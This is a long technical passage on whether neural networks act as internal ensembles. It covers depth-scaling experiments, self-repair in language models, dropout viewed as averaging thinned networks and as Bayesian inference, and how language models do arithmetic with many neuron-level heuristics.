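Liu and colleagues ran a more controlled test on small artificial networks. They built a "teacher" network with 128 layers of random weights and trained "students" with 6 to 48 layers to reproduce its outputs. In one version, every teacher layer had its own independent weights, so the hidden state moved like a random walk. The students' loss fell with depth as a power law with an exponent close to 1, and their layers made even, almost uncorrelated updates, like the middle layers of language models.

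In the other version, all the teacher's layers had the same weights, which made the path smooth. The exponent was near 1 early in training and rose to about 3 once training converged. Liu and colleagues then gave the students a block design that follows curves more accurately. With this design, the exponent rose to about 4 for students of the smooth teacher but stayed near 1 for students of the other teacher, as the theory predicts if only the first group was tracing a curve.

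An exponent near 1 can also result from incomplete training. When the smooth teacher's output probabilities were sharply peaked, the students learned so slowly that training never converged, and the exponent stayed near 1. Language models often have to learn sharply peaked distributions too. Liu and colleagues set this explanation aside because they wanted the depth term to describe fully trained models, but the Chinchilla fit can't show that the models had converged in the relevant sense. Weak correlation between neighbouring updates doesn't rule out a smooth path either, because even students of the smooth teacher made neighbouring updates that were far from parallel. Averaging is still the simplest explanation that fits both the angles and the losses, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another mechanism could produce the same pattern.

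It is also unclear why layers would become so alike. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) points out that Liu and colleagues leave this unexplained, and looks for the cause in attention.

Liu and colleagues allow for some composition. They suggest that layers may form *functional groups*, each with its own job. Averaging would happen within each group, and a deeper model would have more layers per group. To illustrate this, they gave a 36-layer Pythia model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". They added noise to the embeddings of the words "Space Needle", which made the model fail, and then restored one hidden state at a time from a run without the noise.

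Restoring the state at a token of the landmark's name brought the answer back in one group of layers, and restoring it at "downtown" did so in a later group. Since several layers in each group worked, Liu and colleagues concluded that the layers hold redundant copies of the information. This evidence is weak. It comes from a single prompt, and a restored hidden state contains everything the earlier layers wrote, so restoring it can bring back the answer at ten consecutive layers even if only one of them retrieved the fact.

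### Do harder problems use more layers?

Other studies support the idea that the layers fall into at least two groups. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) examined Llama 3.1 70B on school maths problems. Around the middle of the network, the layers' contributions became smaller relative to the residual stream. Most layers in the first half partly erased what was already in the stream, while those in the second half strengthened it. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) found the same switch from erasing to strengthening in Qwen 2.5 models with 28 to 64 layers. In 35 of 36 measurements, the switch came between 56% and 75% of the way through the network, whatever the size of the model. Layers that turn the hidden state by similar amounts can therefore have opposite effects on it, so averaging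 is more plausible within a group than across the whole network.

The second half of Llama 3.1 70B looks most like an ensemble of independent members. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer there, the contributions of the layers after it barely changed, although the late layers affected the output about as much as the early ones. Skipping late layers at earlier tokens also had almost no effect on predictions for later tokens. They concluded that these layers mostly adjust the current prediction and don't produce intermediate results for other layers to use.

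They also tested whether a 14-billion-parameter model does anything that a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family doesn't. They trained linear maps to predict the larger model's hidden states from the smaller model's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, as if the larger model had stretched the same computation over more layers. Both averaging and a smooth path would produce this pattern.

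Researchers disagree more about whether models use extra depth for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of it in competition maths or multi-step questions. Hu and colleagues found none either, on tasks ranging from everyday reasoning to high-school olympiad problems, or in models trained to reason at length before answering. However, they admit that some of their measures are unstable. One measure put the effective depth of a 28-layer model at layer 20 on one task, layer 1 on another and layer 24 on a third.

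Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*. They used a *tuned lens*, a small trained module that turns the hidden state at any layer into a prediction. In Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, and later layers changed about 80% of these predictions. When the final prediction was a word like "the", it first became the top prediction around layer 5, while nouns and verbs did so around layer 20.

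The two findings may be compatible, because Gupta and colleagues recorded when the eventual answer first became the model's top prediction, whereas Csordás and colleagues measured how much each layer affected later computation. A model could settle on "the" by layer 5 and still run the remaining layers as usual, which would also fit the even updates that Liu and colleagues found.

Newer work gives more support to the view that models adapt their use of depth to the problem. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports that models used more layers to combine information across tokens as chains of relationships got longer. The effect was strongest in models fine-tuned on the task without having to preserve their general language ability. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) reports that when models could skip or repeat layers depending on the input, simple inputs often needed only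 a few layers, while harder ones did better with more layers or repeated ones. This suggests that depth does more than reduce noise, though noise reduction could explain part of the result, since a close decision needs a more accurate estimate. Most of these studies used open models from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest current models may use their depth differently.

### Self-repair

Deletion experiments are easiest to interpret if the remaining parts behave as before, but in language models they often don't. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much each later layer added to the logit of the model's original top answer.

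After a layer was replaced, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, which McGrath and colleagues called the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grows new heads. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit, an effect researchers call *self-repair*. This model was trained without dropout, which earlier work had suggested as the cause.

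Suppose five layers each add 1 to the logit of the right answer. If they are independent, deleting one lowers the total from 5 to 4. With 70% self-repair, the other layers make up 0.7 of the loss, so the total falls only to 4.7. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that the deleted layer contributed 0.3, or that the model had a spare copy of it. Surviving a deletion is therefore poor evidence that the layers are independent, because removing one model from an ensemble of separate models doesn't change the outputs of the others.

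Some self-repair doesn't require another component to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) removed single attention heads from several families of models while they processed ordinary text. Repair was common but very uneven, and on some tokens it more than made up for the loss. Possibly 30% of the repair came from the rescaling step before the logits. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, and the model divides the stream by a number proportional to its length, which amplifies everything that remains.

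But rescaling can't be the whole explanation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) presents a way to find the backup components of a particular circuit. When the experimenters removed the circuit's main heads, the method identified the backups with a score of about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score was only 0.40. Holding the rescaling fixed made the signal clearer. So the backups respond to the loss of particular heads, not to damage in general.

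More recent evidence suggests that much of this "repair" is part of normal operation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some heads offset the effects of others in the intact model. If an experimenter removes a head, the head that opposed it has less to offset, so the output falls by less than expected.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar opposition between whole layers, without removing anything. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine between neighbouring layers' updates averaged about −0.2, where 0 would mean unrelated directions. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. It appeared during training, and one model showed no consistent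 sign of it after 5% of its training but clear signs after 21%.

To check that a layer was responding to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's contribution up or down. The later layer's opposition rose and fell almost in proportion. The later layer also cancelled some directions almost completely and strengthened others. The researchers suggest, but did not directly test, that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. At the last part of "1,808,202", for example, a layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the wrong ones.

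Negative cosines are a problem for the simplest version of averaging. If every layer added the same target plus an independent error, two updates would on average point in slightly similar directions, or at worst unrelated ones. They wouldn't consistently oppose each other. The 1/n law could still hold, however. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of −0.2 and all other pairs are independent, the variance of the average is

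(nv − 2 × 0.2 × (n − 1)v)/n² ≈ 0.6v/n

The error is smaller than for independent layers, but it shrinks with depth at the same rate. An exponent of 1 therefore shows at most that the layers' errors don't all point the same way, not that the layers are independent.

Self-repair also seems to conflict with the finding that the late layers of Llama 3.1 70B barely affect each other. This may be partly because Csordás and colleagues measured the change in a layer's whole output, while McGrath and colleagues measured only a layer's effect on one token's logit. A small change in a long vector can make a large difference to a single logit.

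### What the layers would be averaging

An ordinary ensemble averages the complete predictions of its members. In the model that Liu and colleagues propose, the layers contribute estimates of a change to one shared state, and the network adds these to the state before making a single prediction. Apart from the final rescaling, adding to the state means adding logits, so even if the averaging account is right, the network does not compute a mixture of predictions.

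The middle layers update nearly every token, so their estimates apply broadly. In the ideal case, each is an estimate of the whole change F rather than a narrow rule about a few inputs. But they estimate a change to the hidden state, which is different from predicting the next token.

Separability is doubtful for the same reason. Models can work without one of their middle layers, but this doesn't show that a single middle layer can work without the others. A more direct test would keep the first and last layers, run only one middle layer, multiply its output by the number of middle layers and check whether the predictions still made sense. If the layers in a group estimate the same change, the predictions should be noisy but recognisable. The weak correlation between neighbouring updates suggests that they would be very noisy, since each layer's error would have to be much larger than the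 part of its update that it shares with its neighbour.

The averaging model weights its layers more like an ordinary ensemble than a Bayesian mixture. Each layer has the same weight, 1/n, however well it predicted earlier tokens. In a real model, the layers' updates differ in size, but those sizes don't depend on past accuracy either.

The layers of a language model differ most clearly from a committee in that they aren't independent. In most of the model families that Patrawala and colleagues studied, each layer partly reverses what the previous one added. The layers may well reduce each other's errors, but at least part of the reduction comes from one layer correcting another, which separately trained models can't do.

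## Does dropout train an ensemble?

Most of the networks described so far still worked after losing layers, though they hadn't been trained to. *Dropout* trains a network to work with parts missing by switching off a random selection of *units*, the individual numbers that make up a layer's output, at every training step. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced the method to reduce *overfitting*, in which a network learns quirks of its training examples that don't recur in new data.

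The researchers who introduced dropout gave two explanations of why it works. One is that a unit can no longer rely on particular other units to correct its mistakes, so it has to learn something useful in many contexts. The other is that dropout trains an enormous number of networks and averages them. If the second explanation is right, dropout is the clearest case of an ensemble inside one network.

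### Thinned networks

*Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) describes a method that, for each training example, keeps each unit with probability p and sets the others to zero. A typical p is 0.5 for units in the hidden layers (those between input and output) and 0.8 for inputs. The remaining units form a *thinned network*, which makes a prediction. Gradient descent adjusts only the weights that this thinned network used, and the next example gets a new random selection of units, or *mask*. At test time the network uses every unit and multiplies each unit's outgoing weights by p, because more units are active than during training.

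On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the best published result for an ordinary network without extra tricks was 160 errors on 10,000 test images. Hinton and colleagues reduced this to about 130 by dropping half of the hidden units, and to about 110 by also dropping a fifth of the pixels.

A network with n droppable units contains 2ⁿ thinned networks, which all share one set of weights. With 2,048 hidden units, that is about 10⁶¹⁶ networks. A million training steps on a hundred images each would sample at most 10⁸ of them, so almost all members of the supposed ensemble are never trained directly. These members can still predict well, because their weights were trained as parts of other members.

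### Why halving the weights takes an average

The test-time rule looks like a rough correction, but for a single softmax layer with p = 0.5 it computes an exact average over all the thinned networks. Let the layer have inputs x₁ to xₙ, a weight wᵢₖ from input i to answer k, and a constant bₖ for each answer. A mask m sets each mᵢ to 1 or 0. The thinned network's logit for answer k is

zₖ(m) = m₁x₁w₁ₖ + … + mₙxₙwₙₖ + bₖ

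and its probability for that answer is exp(zₖ(m))/Z(m), where Z(m) is the sum of the exponentials over all answers. The *geometric mean* of M numbers is the Mth root of their product, or equivalently e raised to the average of their logarithms. Over all 2ⁿ masks, the geometric mean of the probabilities for answer k is therefore

exp(average of zₖ(m)) / exp(average of log Z(m))

The denominator is the same for every answer, so it cancels when we rescale the results to sum to one. In the numerator, each input is present in half of the masks, so the average logit is x₁w₁ₖ/2 + … + xₙwₙₖ/2 + bₖ. This is the logit of the full network with its weights halved.

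For example, suppose one unit adds 3 to the logit of "cat" and another adds 1 to the logit of "dog":

| Units present | Logit of cat | Logit of dog | Probability of cat | Probability of dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| First only | 3 | 0 | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Geometric mean of the four | | | 0.580 | 0.213 |
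| Geometric mean, rescaled | | | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Full network, weights halved | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.269 |

An arithmetic average of the four networks would give "cat" a probability of 0.65, and so would a Bayesian mixture with equal weights. Dropout averages logits instead, so its average is not a mixture in that sense.

Hinton and colleagues point out that, unless the thinned networks all agree, the geometric mean gives the correct answer a higher log probability than they do on average. This is because the unscaled geometric means sum to less than one (0.793 in the example), so rescaling raises them all. This guarantee is weaker than the one for a Bayesian mixture, which limits how far the mixture's log probability can fall below its best member's. For a geometric mean, the gap can be arbitrarily large if another member gives the correct answer a probability near zero.

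The result also covers a network with one hidden layer if only the hidden units can be dropped, because no nonlinear step comes between the mask and the softmax. In deeper networks it is only approximate. Suppose a unit in the second hidden layer sets negative totals to zero and receives 2 from one unit below and −2 from another. It outputs 2 when only the first is present and 0 in the other three cases, so its average output is 0.5. With both present and the weights halved, it receives 1 − 1 and outputs 0. The average and the halved-weight output agree only if the unit's total stays on the same side of zero whichever units are dropped.

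### A million subnetworks

Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013), in *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, checked the approximation on networks small enough to enumerate every dropout mask. Each network had two hidden layers of ten units, which gives 2²⁰ masks (just over a million). For each of seven binary classification tasks, such as telling 1s from 7s or spruce-fir from lodgepole pine, they trained 50 networks with different settings. They then ran every test example through every thinned network.

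The halved weights and the exact geometric mean gave test errors that did not differ significantly on any task. The error rates of the arithmetic and geometric means were never more than 0.75 percentage points apart. But similar error rates don't show that the probabilities match, because error rates only measure whether answers are right or wrong. In the example above, 0.73 and 0.65 would both count as "cat".

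The approximation also seems to work in larger networks, which have too many masks to enumerate. On MNIST, Srivastava and colleagues had to average about 50 randomly sampled thinned networks to match the accuracy of a single pass with scaled weights. By contrast, in the residual networks that Yan and colleagues studied, which had not been trained with blocks missing, averaging all the subnetworks almost never gave the full network's answer.

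So a dropout network approximately averages its thinned networks. To investigate whether this explains its accuracy, Warde-Farley and colleagues compared dropout with *bagging*, which trains each model separately on its own random resample of the data and averages them all with equal weight. They trained 360 networks on MNIST this way, each with a random mask that stayed fixed throughout. These networks had the same kinds of structure as dropout's thinned networks but shared no weights. Together they misclassified 1.66% of test images, compared with 1.06% for a single network trained with dropout.

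The comparison is somewhat unfair to the separate networks. Warde-Farley and colleagues had chosen the training settings to suit dropout, and 360 networks are far fewer than 2ⁿ. Resampling may also have hurt, as it did when Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried it. Still, if averaging were the whole explanation, the separate networks should have come closer. Sharing weights apparently helps beyond averaging, which fits Hinton and colleagues' first explanation, that each unit learns to be useful in many contexts.

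Another experiment tested whether the random noise alone was responsible. In ordinary dropout, each update improves the sampled thinned network's own prediction. Warde-Farley and colleagues devised a variant, *dropout boosting*, that samples masks the same way and changes only the sampled network's weights, but each update improves the whole ensemble's prediction.

The two goals can differ a great deal. Suppose two members choose between two answers, and the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's is 5 for the first member and −3 for the second. The average difference is 1, so the ensemble gives the correct answer a probability of 0.73, the same as a pair whose differences are both 1. Dropout boosting would score the two pairs equally. Ordinary dropout would penalise the first pair heavily, because its second member gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.05.

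Across 50 matched networks, dropout consistently beat plain gradient descent, while dropout boosting on average did not. Dropout and dropout boosting used the same noise, so noise alone can't explain dropout's advantage. The difference is in how training scores the subnetworks. Ordinary training scores only the full output, whereas dropout scores each sampled subnetwork on its own prediction, which pushes subnetworks towards being complete predictors. It doesn't do this for single units, because they never have to predict alone.

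### One step per network

Each model in a bagged ensemble trains until it fits its data, whereas a thinned network usually gets at most one training step. Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues therefore argued in *Maxout Networks* (2013) that dropout resembles bagging only if each step has a large enough effect to make the thinned network fit the current example well.

If the steps are very small, the weights barely change between one mask and the next, so a thousand steps with a thousand masks add up to roughly one larger step along the average gradient. This amounts to training one set of weights to do well on average with randomly dropped units, and describing it as fitting many separate models adds little. In practice, though, dropout uses large steps. Srivastava and colleagues recommend a learning rate 10 to 100 times the best one for an ordinary network, with a cap on the weights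 to keep them from growing out of control.

The gradient also has to depend on the mask. If it is nearly the same whichever units are missing, dropout reduces to ordinary gradient descent. Goodfellow and colleagues found that this can happen in part of a network. Units that set negative totals to zero pass no gradient back while they are at zero, and with dropout the share of time they spent at zero rose from less than 5% to 60%. The researchers proposed *maxout* units instead, which output the largest of several weighted sums and always pass some gradient back. In networks trained on MNIST, the first layer's gradient varied 3.4 times as much from mask to mask with maxout units as with units that set negative totals to zero. For the output layer, the ratio was only 1.4.

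On this account, the same network can resemble a bagged ensemble near its output and a single model near its input. But large training steps can't turn the members into separate models, because a step that fits one thinned network to an example also changes every other network that shares any of its weights. Later steps can also undo the fit.

### Dropout as Bayesian inference

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed keeping dropout on at test time, a method called *Monte Carlo dropout*. They run the same input through the network many times with different masks, take the average as the prediction and use the spread to measure the model's uncertainty. In one example, they trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii and used them to predict values well beyond the end of the data. A standard dropout network confidently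 gave an implausible value. Monte Carlo dropout also gave an implausible value, but the spread was wide enough for a user to see that the prediction was uncertain.

Their justification comes from *variational inference*, a method for approximating a posterior distribution that is too hard to compute. It searches a family of simpler distributions for the member closest to the true posterior. Gal and Ghahramani chose distributions over weight matrices in which each column is zero with a fixed probability. They showed that finding the closest member of this family is approximately the same as ordinary dropout training with a penalty on large weights. Training this way therefore approximates the posterior of a *deep Gaussian process*, a model that assigns probabilities directly to functions.

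Critics object that the spread of a dropout network's predictions depends too much on the fixed dropout probability. A posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates, as it did in the coin example when heads kept coming up. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proved in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that duplicating every example in a dataset leaves the distribution of a dropout network's predictions unchanged. This is because duplication doesn't change the average loss that training minimises, and the dropout rate is fixed in advance.

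They call the result "somewhat contrived", and it assumes that the penalty on weights stays the same, whereas in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation the penalty shrinks as the data grow. But the problem also appears without any penalty. Suppose the data follow y = 2x exactly, and a model predicts y = wx but drops its input half the time. Training sets w to 2, because w has no effect on the prediction when the input is dropped. At x = 1, half of the passes then predict 2 and half predict 0, so the standard deviation is 1 whether the model was trained on ten examples or ten million. If the model has a hundred copies of the input, each with its own weight and its own chance of being dropped, the best weights give an average of 1.98 with a standard deviation of about 0.2. The spread depends on the dropout rate and the number of copies, and more data wouldn't reduce it. In a nonlinear network, training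 can change how sensitive the output is to the mask, so the data can affect the spread, but nothing ensures that they do so in the right way.

Model size also seems to matter in practice. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) reports that the uncertainty measured by Monte Carlo dropout collapsed in very large models, sometimes even when there was little training data. Ordinary ensembles had the same problem.

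Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, examined MC dropout's approximating distribution, which puts all its probability on a finite set of models, one for each mask. Training chooses a single list of weights, and every other model is that list with some weights set to zero. A model's probability depends only on how many weights its mask keeps, not on how well the model fits the data. When Le Folgoc and colleagues fitted a curve with ten adjustable weights, the distribution consisted of 1,024 curves, none of which was the true one.

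Missing the exact truth is a weak objection on its own, since any finite ensemble would almost certainly miss it too. The arbitrary positions and weights of the members are a more serious problem. Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest reading dropout as a different Bayesian model, in which the masks have a prior that the method samples from without updating. *Variational Bayesian dropout pitfalls and fixes* also shows that the original derivation minimises an ill-defined quantity, because a distribution concentrated on isolated points can be infinitely far from a smooth posterior by the usual measure.

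Recent experiments support the practical worry. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) trained small networks on points from a known curve, leaving a gap in the middle. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network both became less certain inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the spread of predictions from Monte Carlo dropout stayed roughly constant. When they pooled networks trained from different random starting points, the spread widened where data were missing, and it resembled the Bayesian methods even more closely without dropout. The disagreement that tracked missing data therefore came from an ordinary ensemble of separately trained networks and was largely absent among the thinned networks within each one.

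One response is to learn the dropout rate. *Concrete Dropout* (2017) does this by gradient descent, so that the rate can respond to the amount of data. This can correct the overall spread, but it still doesn't give individual thinned networks more weight for predicting well. Many users set the rate by hand anyway. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) reports choosing a rate of 12.5% because it gave the best accuracy, so the spread was a by-product of that choice.

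### Dropping whole layers

*Stochastic depth* applies the same idea to residual blocks, removing a random set of them at each training step. At test time the network uses every block and scales each one's output by the probability of keeping that block in training. Since nonlinear layers follow nearly every block, this scaling also only approximates an average.

Dropping layers may again help mainly by reducing overfitting. *No Train No Gain* (2023) examined a version for the language model BERT and found that it prevented overfitting when training went over the same text many times. The original study of that version had used 186 passes over its data.

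### Complete predictors with fixed weights

Thinned networks meet the criteria of scope and separability better than paths through a residual network or layers of a language model do. Each thinned network gives a full probability distribution for any input, and each can run alone, as it does during training. Each is therefore a complete hypothesis, although a few are useless, such as the one with no units left.

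The thinned networks fail the weighting test because their shares in the average don't depend on how well they predict. With p = 0.5, all the shares are equal, and with any other p, a network's share depends on how many units it keeps. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge this difference and call the Bayesian weighting "the more correct approach". They compared the methods on a small genetics dataset, where the task was to predict how cells edit RNA. An ordinary network scored 440 bits, a dropout network 567 and a Bayesian neural network 623 (higher is better). Dropout achieved about two-thirds of the Bayesian network's improvement without weighting its members by their success, though it used thousands of hidden units and the Bayesian network used only a few tens.

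Training can't increase one thinned network's share of the ensemble by reducing the others', but it can favour some networks indirectly by changing the shared weights.

The members are also not independent. With p = 0.5, two thinned networks chosen at random share half of their units on average. Training also pushes them to agree, because each has to give the right answer to the same examples. This agreement makes the halved-weight approximation more accurate, but it also makes the members more likely to share mistakes, as they did in the gap in the data.

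### Dropout in language models

Dropout has become less common as training sets have grown. Hinton and colleagues dropped half of the hidden units in 2012. BERT, GPT-2 and T5, language models from 2018 to 2020, used a rate of 10%, and the LLaMA paper reported no dropout in 2023. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) compared different dropout rates in BERT and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The models trained without dropout predicted text better and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout only in the first 35% of training was also worse than not using it.

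The likely reason is that these models see their training data only once, so they have little opportunity to overfit. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) had already suggested setting dropout to zero for the first pass and raising it if the data repeat. Dropout could therefore become useful again if developers run short of new text. The developers of the strongest current models generally don't publish their dropout settings, and the largest model in the 2025 experiments was small by today's standards.

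Liu, Bauer and Manning also tried to change facts stored in the BERT models. One of two editing methods worked better on models trained without dropout, and the other worked equally well on models trained with or without it. They suggest that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact, so that editing one leaves the others in place, but they did not look for the copies directly. Even if they are right, dropout can't be the only source of redundancy in language models, because McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without it.

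## How do language models do arithmetic with many small rules?

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that language models answer short sums largely by adding up the outputs of individual neurons, a mechanism they called a "bag of heuristics". Each of these neurons responds to a simple numerical pattern and slightly raises the logits of matching answers. Unlike a thinned network in a dropout ensemble, a single neuron can't answer a question by itself.

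Researchers wanted to know whether language models do arithmetic with a general procedure, like the column method children learn at school, or recall sums from their training text. They concluded that the models do something in between, combining many simple memorised rules that together usually produce the right number.

### Finding the circuit

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, none of which had extra training in arithmetic. Each prompt was an arithmetic problem such as "226 − 68 =", with two whole numbers from 0 to 300 and one of the four basic operations, ignoring remainders in division. The models treat whole numbers as single tokens up to a limit of about 1,000 for the Llama models and 520 for the other two. The researchers used only problems whose answers stayed within that limit, so a model had to produce the whole answer in one step, without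 writing out any working.

The models differed greatly in accuracy:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

Half of the division problems had the answer 0, which helped the weaker models. The main experiments used Llama3-8B and sums that it answered correctly.

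To find out which components matter, Nikankin and colleagues used *activation patching*, the kind of replacement McGrath and colleagues made when they found self-repair. While the model processed "226 − 68 =", they replaced one component's activity at one token with its activity on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If this made the model less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, the component mattered.

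The components that mattered form a *circuit*, a small part of a network that carries out a particular task. The first feed-forward layer adds information about each number, such as whether it is above 100 or ends in 8. A few attention heads then copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, at the equals sign. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed twenty. Feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then raise the logit of the answer. Simple classifiers trained to predict the answer from the model's hidden states worked well only at the equals sign and from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

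The researchers tested the circuit by replacing the activity of each component outside it with that component's average over all the arithmetic prompts. They then calculated the circuit's *faithfulness*, which compares the logit of the correct answer with the highest logit. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the intact model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with every component held at its average. The circuit scored 0.96 on average, and its lowest score was 0.90, for multiplication.

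Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance, but the circuit could still get fewer than 96% of the sums right. Suppose the highest logit is always 20, and the correct answer's logit is 10 when every component is set to its average. A faithfulness of 0.96 would raise the correct answer's logit to 19.6, so some other number would still come first.

### Two hundred neurons per layer

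The output of a feed-forward layer is a sum with one term for each neuron:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Here aᵢ is the neuron's activation, a single number that depends on the input. The *value vector* vᵢ is a list of numbers that is the same for every input after training. Apart from the final rescaling, each neuron therefore directly adds a fixed pattern of logits, multiplied by its activation.

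In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed reading each neuron as a small memory. It activates when the input matches a certain pattern, and its value vector then raises the logits of certain tokens. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer language model and asked graduate students to examine the texts that activated each neuron most. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, such as texts ending in the word "substitutes" or texts about television shows.

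When Nikankin and colleagues patched neurons one at a time, few had much effect on the answers. For each operation, they kept the 200 neurons with the largest effects in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, and held all the others in the second half of the network at their average activity. Faithfulness, a measure of how well the reduced network reproduces the full model's behavior, stayed high.

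In this test, the other neurons still contributed their average output, which was the same for every sum. Most of them probably respond to features that don't vary between sums, such as the language or topic of a text, so holding them constant changes little. The 200 neurons are enough because they carry most of the differences between sums that the answer depends on.

Each operation has a set of 3,200 neurons across 16 layers. On average, for two operations, 54% of the neurons in either set were in both.

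### Direct and indirect heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each of these neurons' activation for every pair of operands and looked for patterns. They found five main types:

| Type of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | The result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The result of a subtraction is divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | The result of an addition has 6 as its tens digit |
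| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal, so subtraction gives 0 |
| Several results | The result of a division is 4, 5 or 7 |

Range, remainder and digit rules can also apply to a single operand. For example, a neuron may fire when the first number is even.

In a *direct heuristic*, the neuron responds to a pattern that involves both operands, and its value vector raises the logits of matching answers. The tokens that the divisible-by-8 neuron promotes most include 192, 384 and 288. In an *indirect heuristic*, the neuron responds to only one operand. Its value vector often passes on a feature that later layers can use, such as "the second number is below 100", rather than promoting plausible answers.

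Nikankin and colleagues classified the neurons automatically by testing each one against each rule. If a rule fits k of the possible arithmetic problems, they took the k problems on which the neuron was most active and counted how many fitted the rule. For direct heuristics, they instead ranked the problems by activation multiplied by the logit that the value vector gives the correct answer. A neuron got the rule's label if at least 60% of its top k problems fitted the rule, and it could have several labels. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation followed at least one rule.

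The 60% threshold is stricter for narrow rules than for broad ones. About half of all sums have an even first number, so a neuron whose activation didn't depend on whether that number was even would still match the rule on about 50% of its list. For a rule about a particular remainder on division by 13, the match by chance would be only about 8%.

A follow-up suggests that the labels are informative but not very precise. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested Llama 3 models on the same problems written as bare sums, Python code and word problems. Many of the same neurons were important in all three formats. In the 8-billion-parameter model, nearly all the shared neurons for addition, subtraction and multiplication got a label in every format. The labels agreed across formats far more than chance would predict, but only 31% of the neurons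 had exactly the same types of rule in all three, averaged over the four operations.

### Working out 226 − 68

A simplified example shows how rules that are too vague to give an answer alone can produce one together. Suppose three direct heuristics are active for 226 − 68, and each adds 5 to the logit of every number that fits its rule. The first rule covers numbers from 150 to 180, the second numbers ending in 8, and the third numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3.

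| Candidate | From 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 | Total added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 168 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 155 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 188 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 160 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Of the numbers from 0 to 999, 31 fit the range rule, 100 end in 8 and 333 leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 meets all three conditions. If all other logits are zero, softmax gives 158 a probability of 0.76.

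A neuron could follow any of these rules without first working out the answer. The last digit of the result depends only on the last digits of the operands. Here, 6 − 8 is −2, and adding 10 gives 8. The remainder depends only on the operands' remainders, which are 1 and 2. Subtracting them gives −1, and adding 3 gives 2. Finding the range requires only the approximate size of each number. The column method, by contrast, requires borrowing from the next column because 6 is smaller than 8.

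The result depends on adding logits. If each rule were a separate predictor and the model averaged their probabilities with equal weights, 158 would get only 1.3%, barely more than the 1.2% each for 168 and 178. Other weights could raise 158 to at most 2.7%, the probability it gets from the range rule alone, because an average can't exceed its largest value. Adding logits multiplies probabilities, and *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) explains that a product of many vague predictors can be sharp, whereas a mixture always spreads its probability at least as widely as its members do on average.

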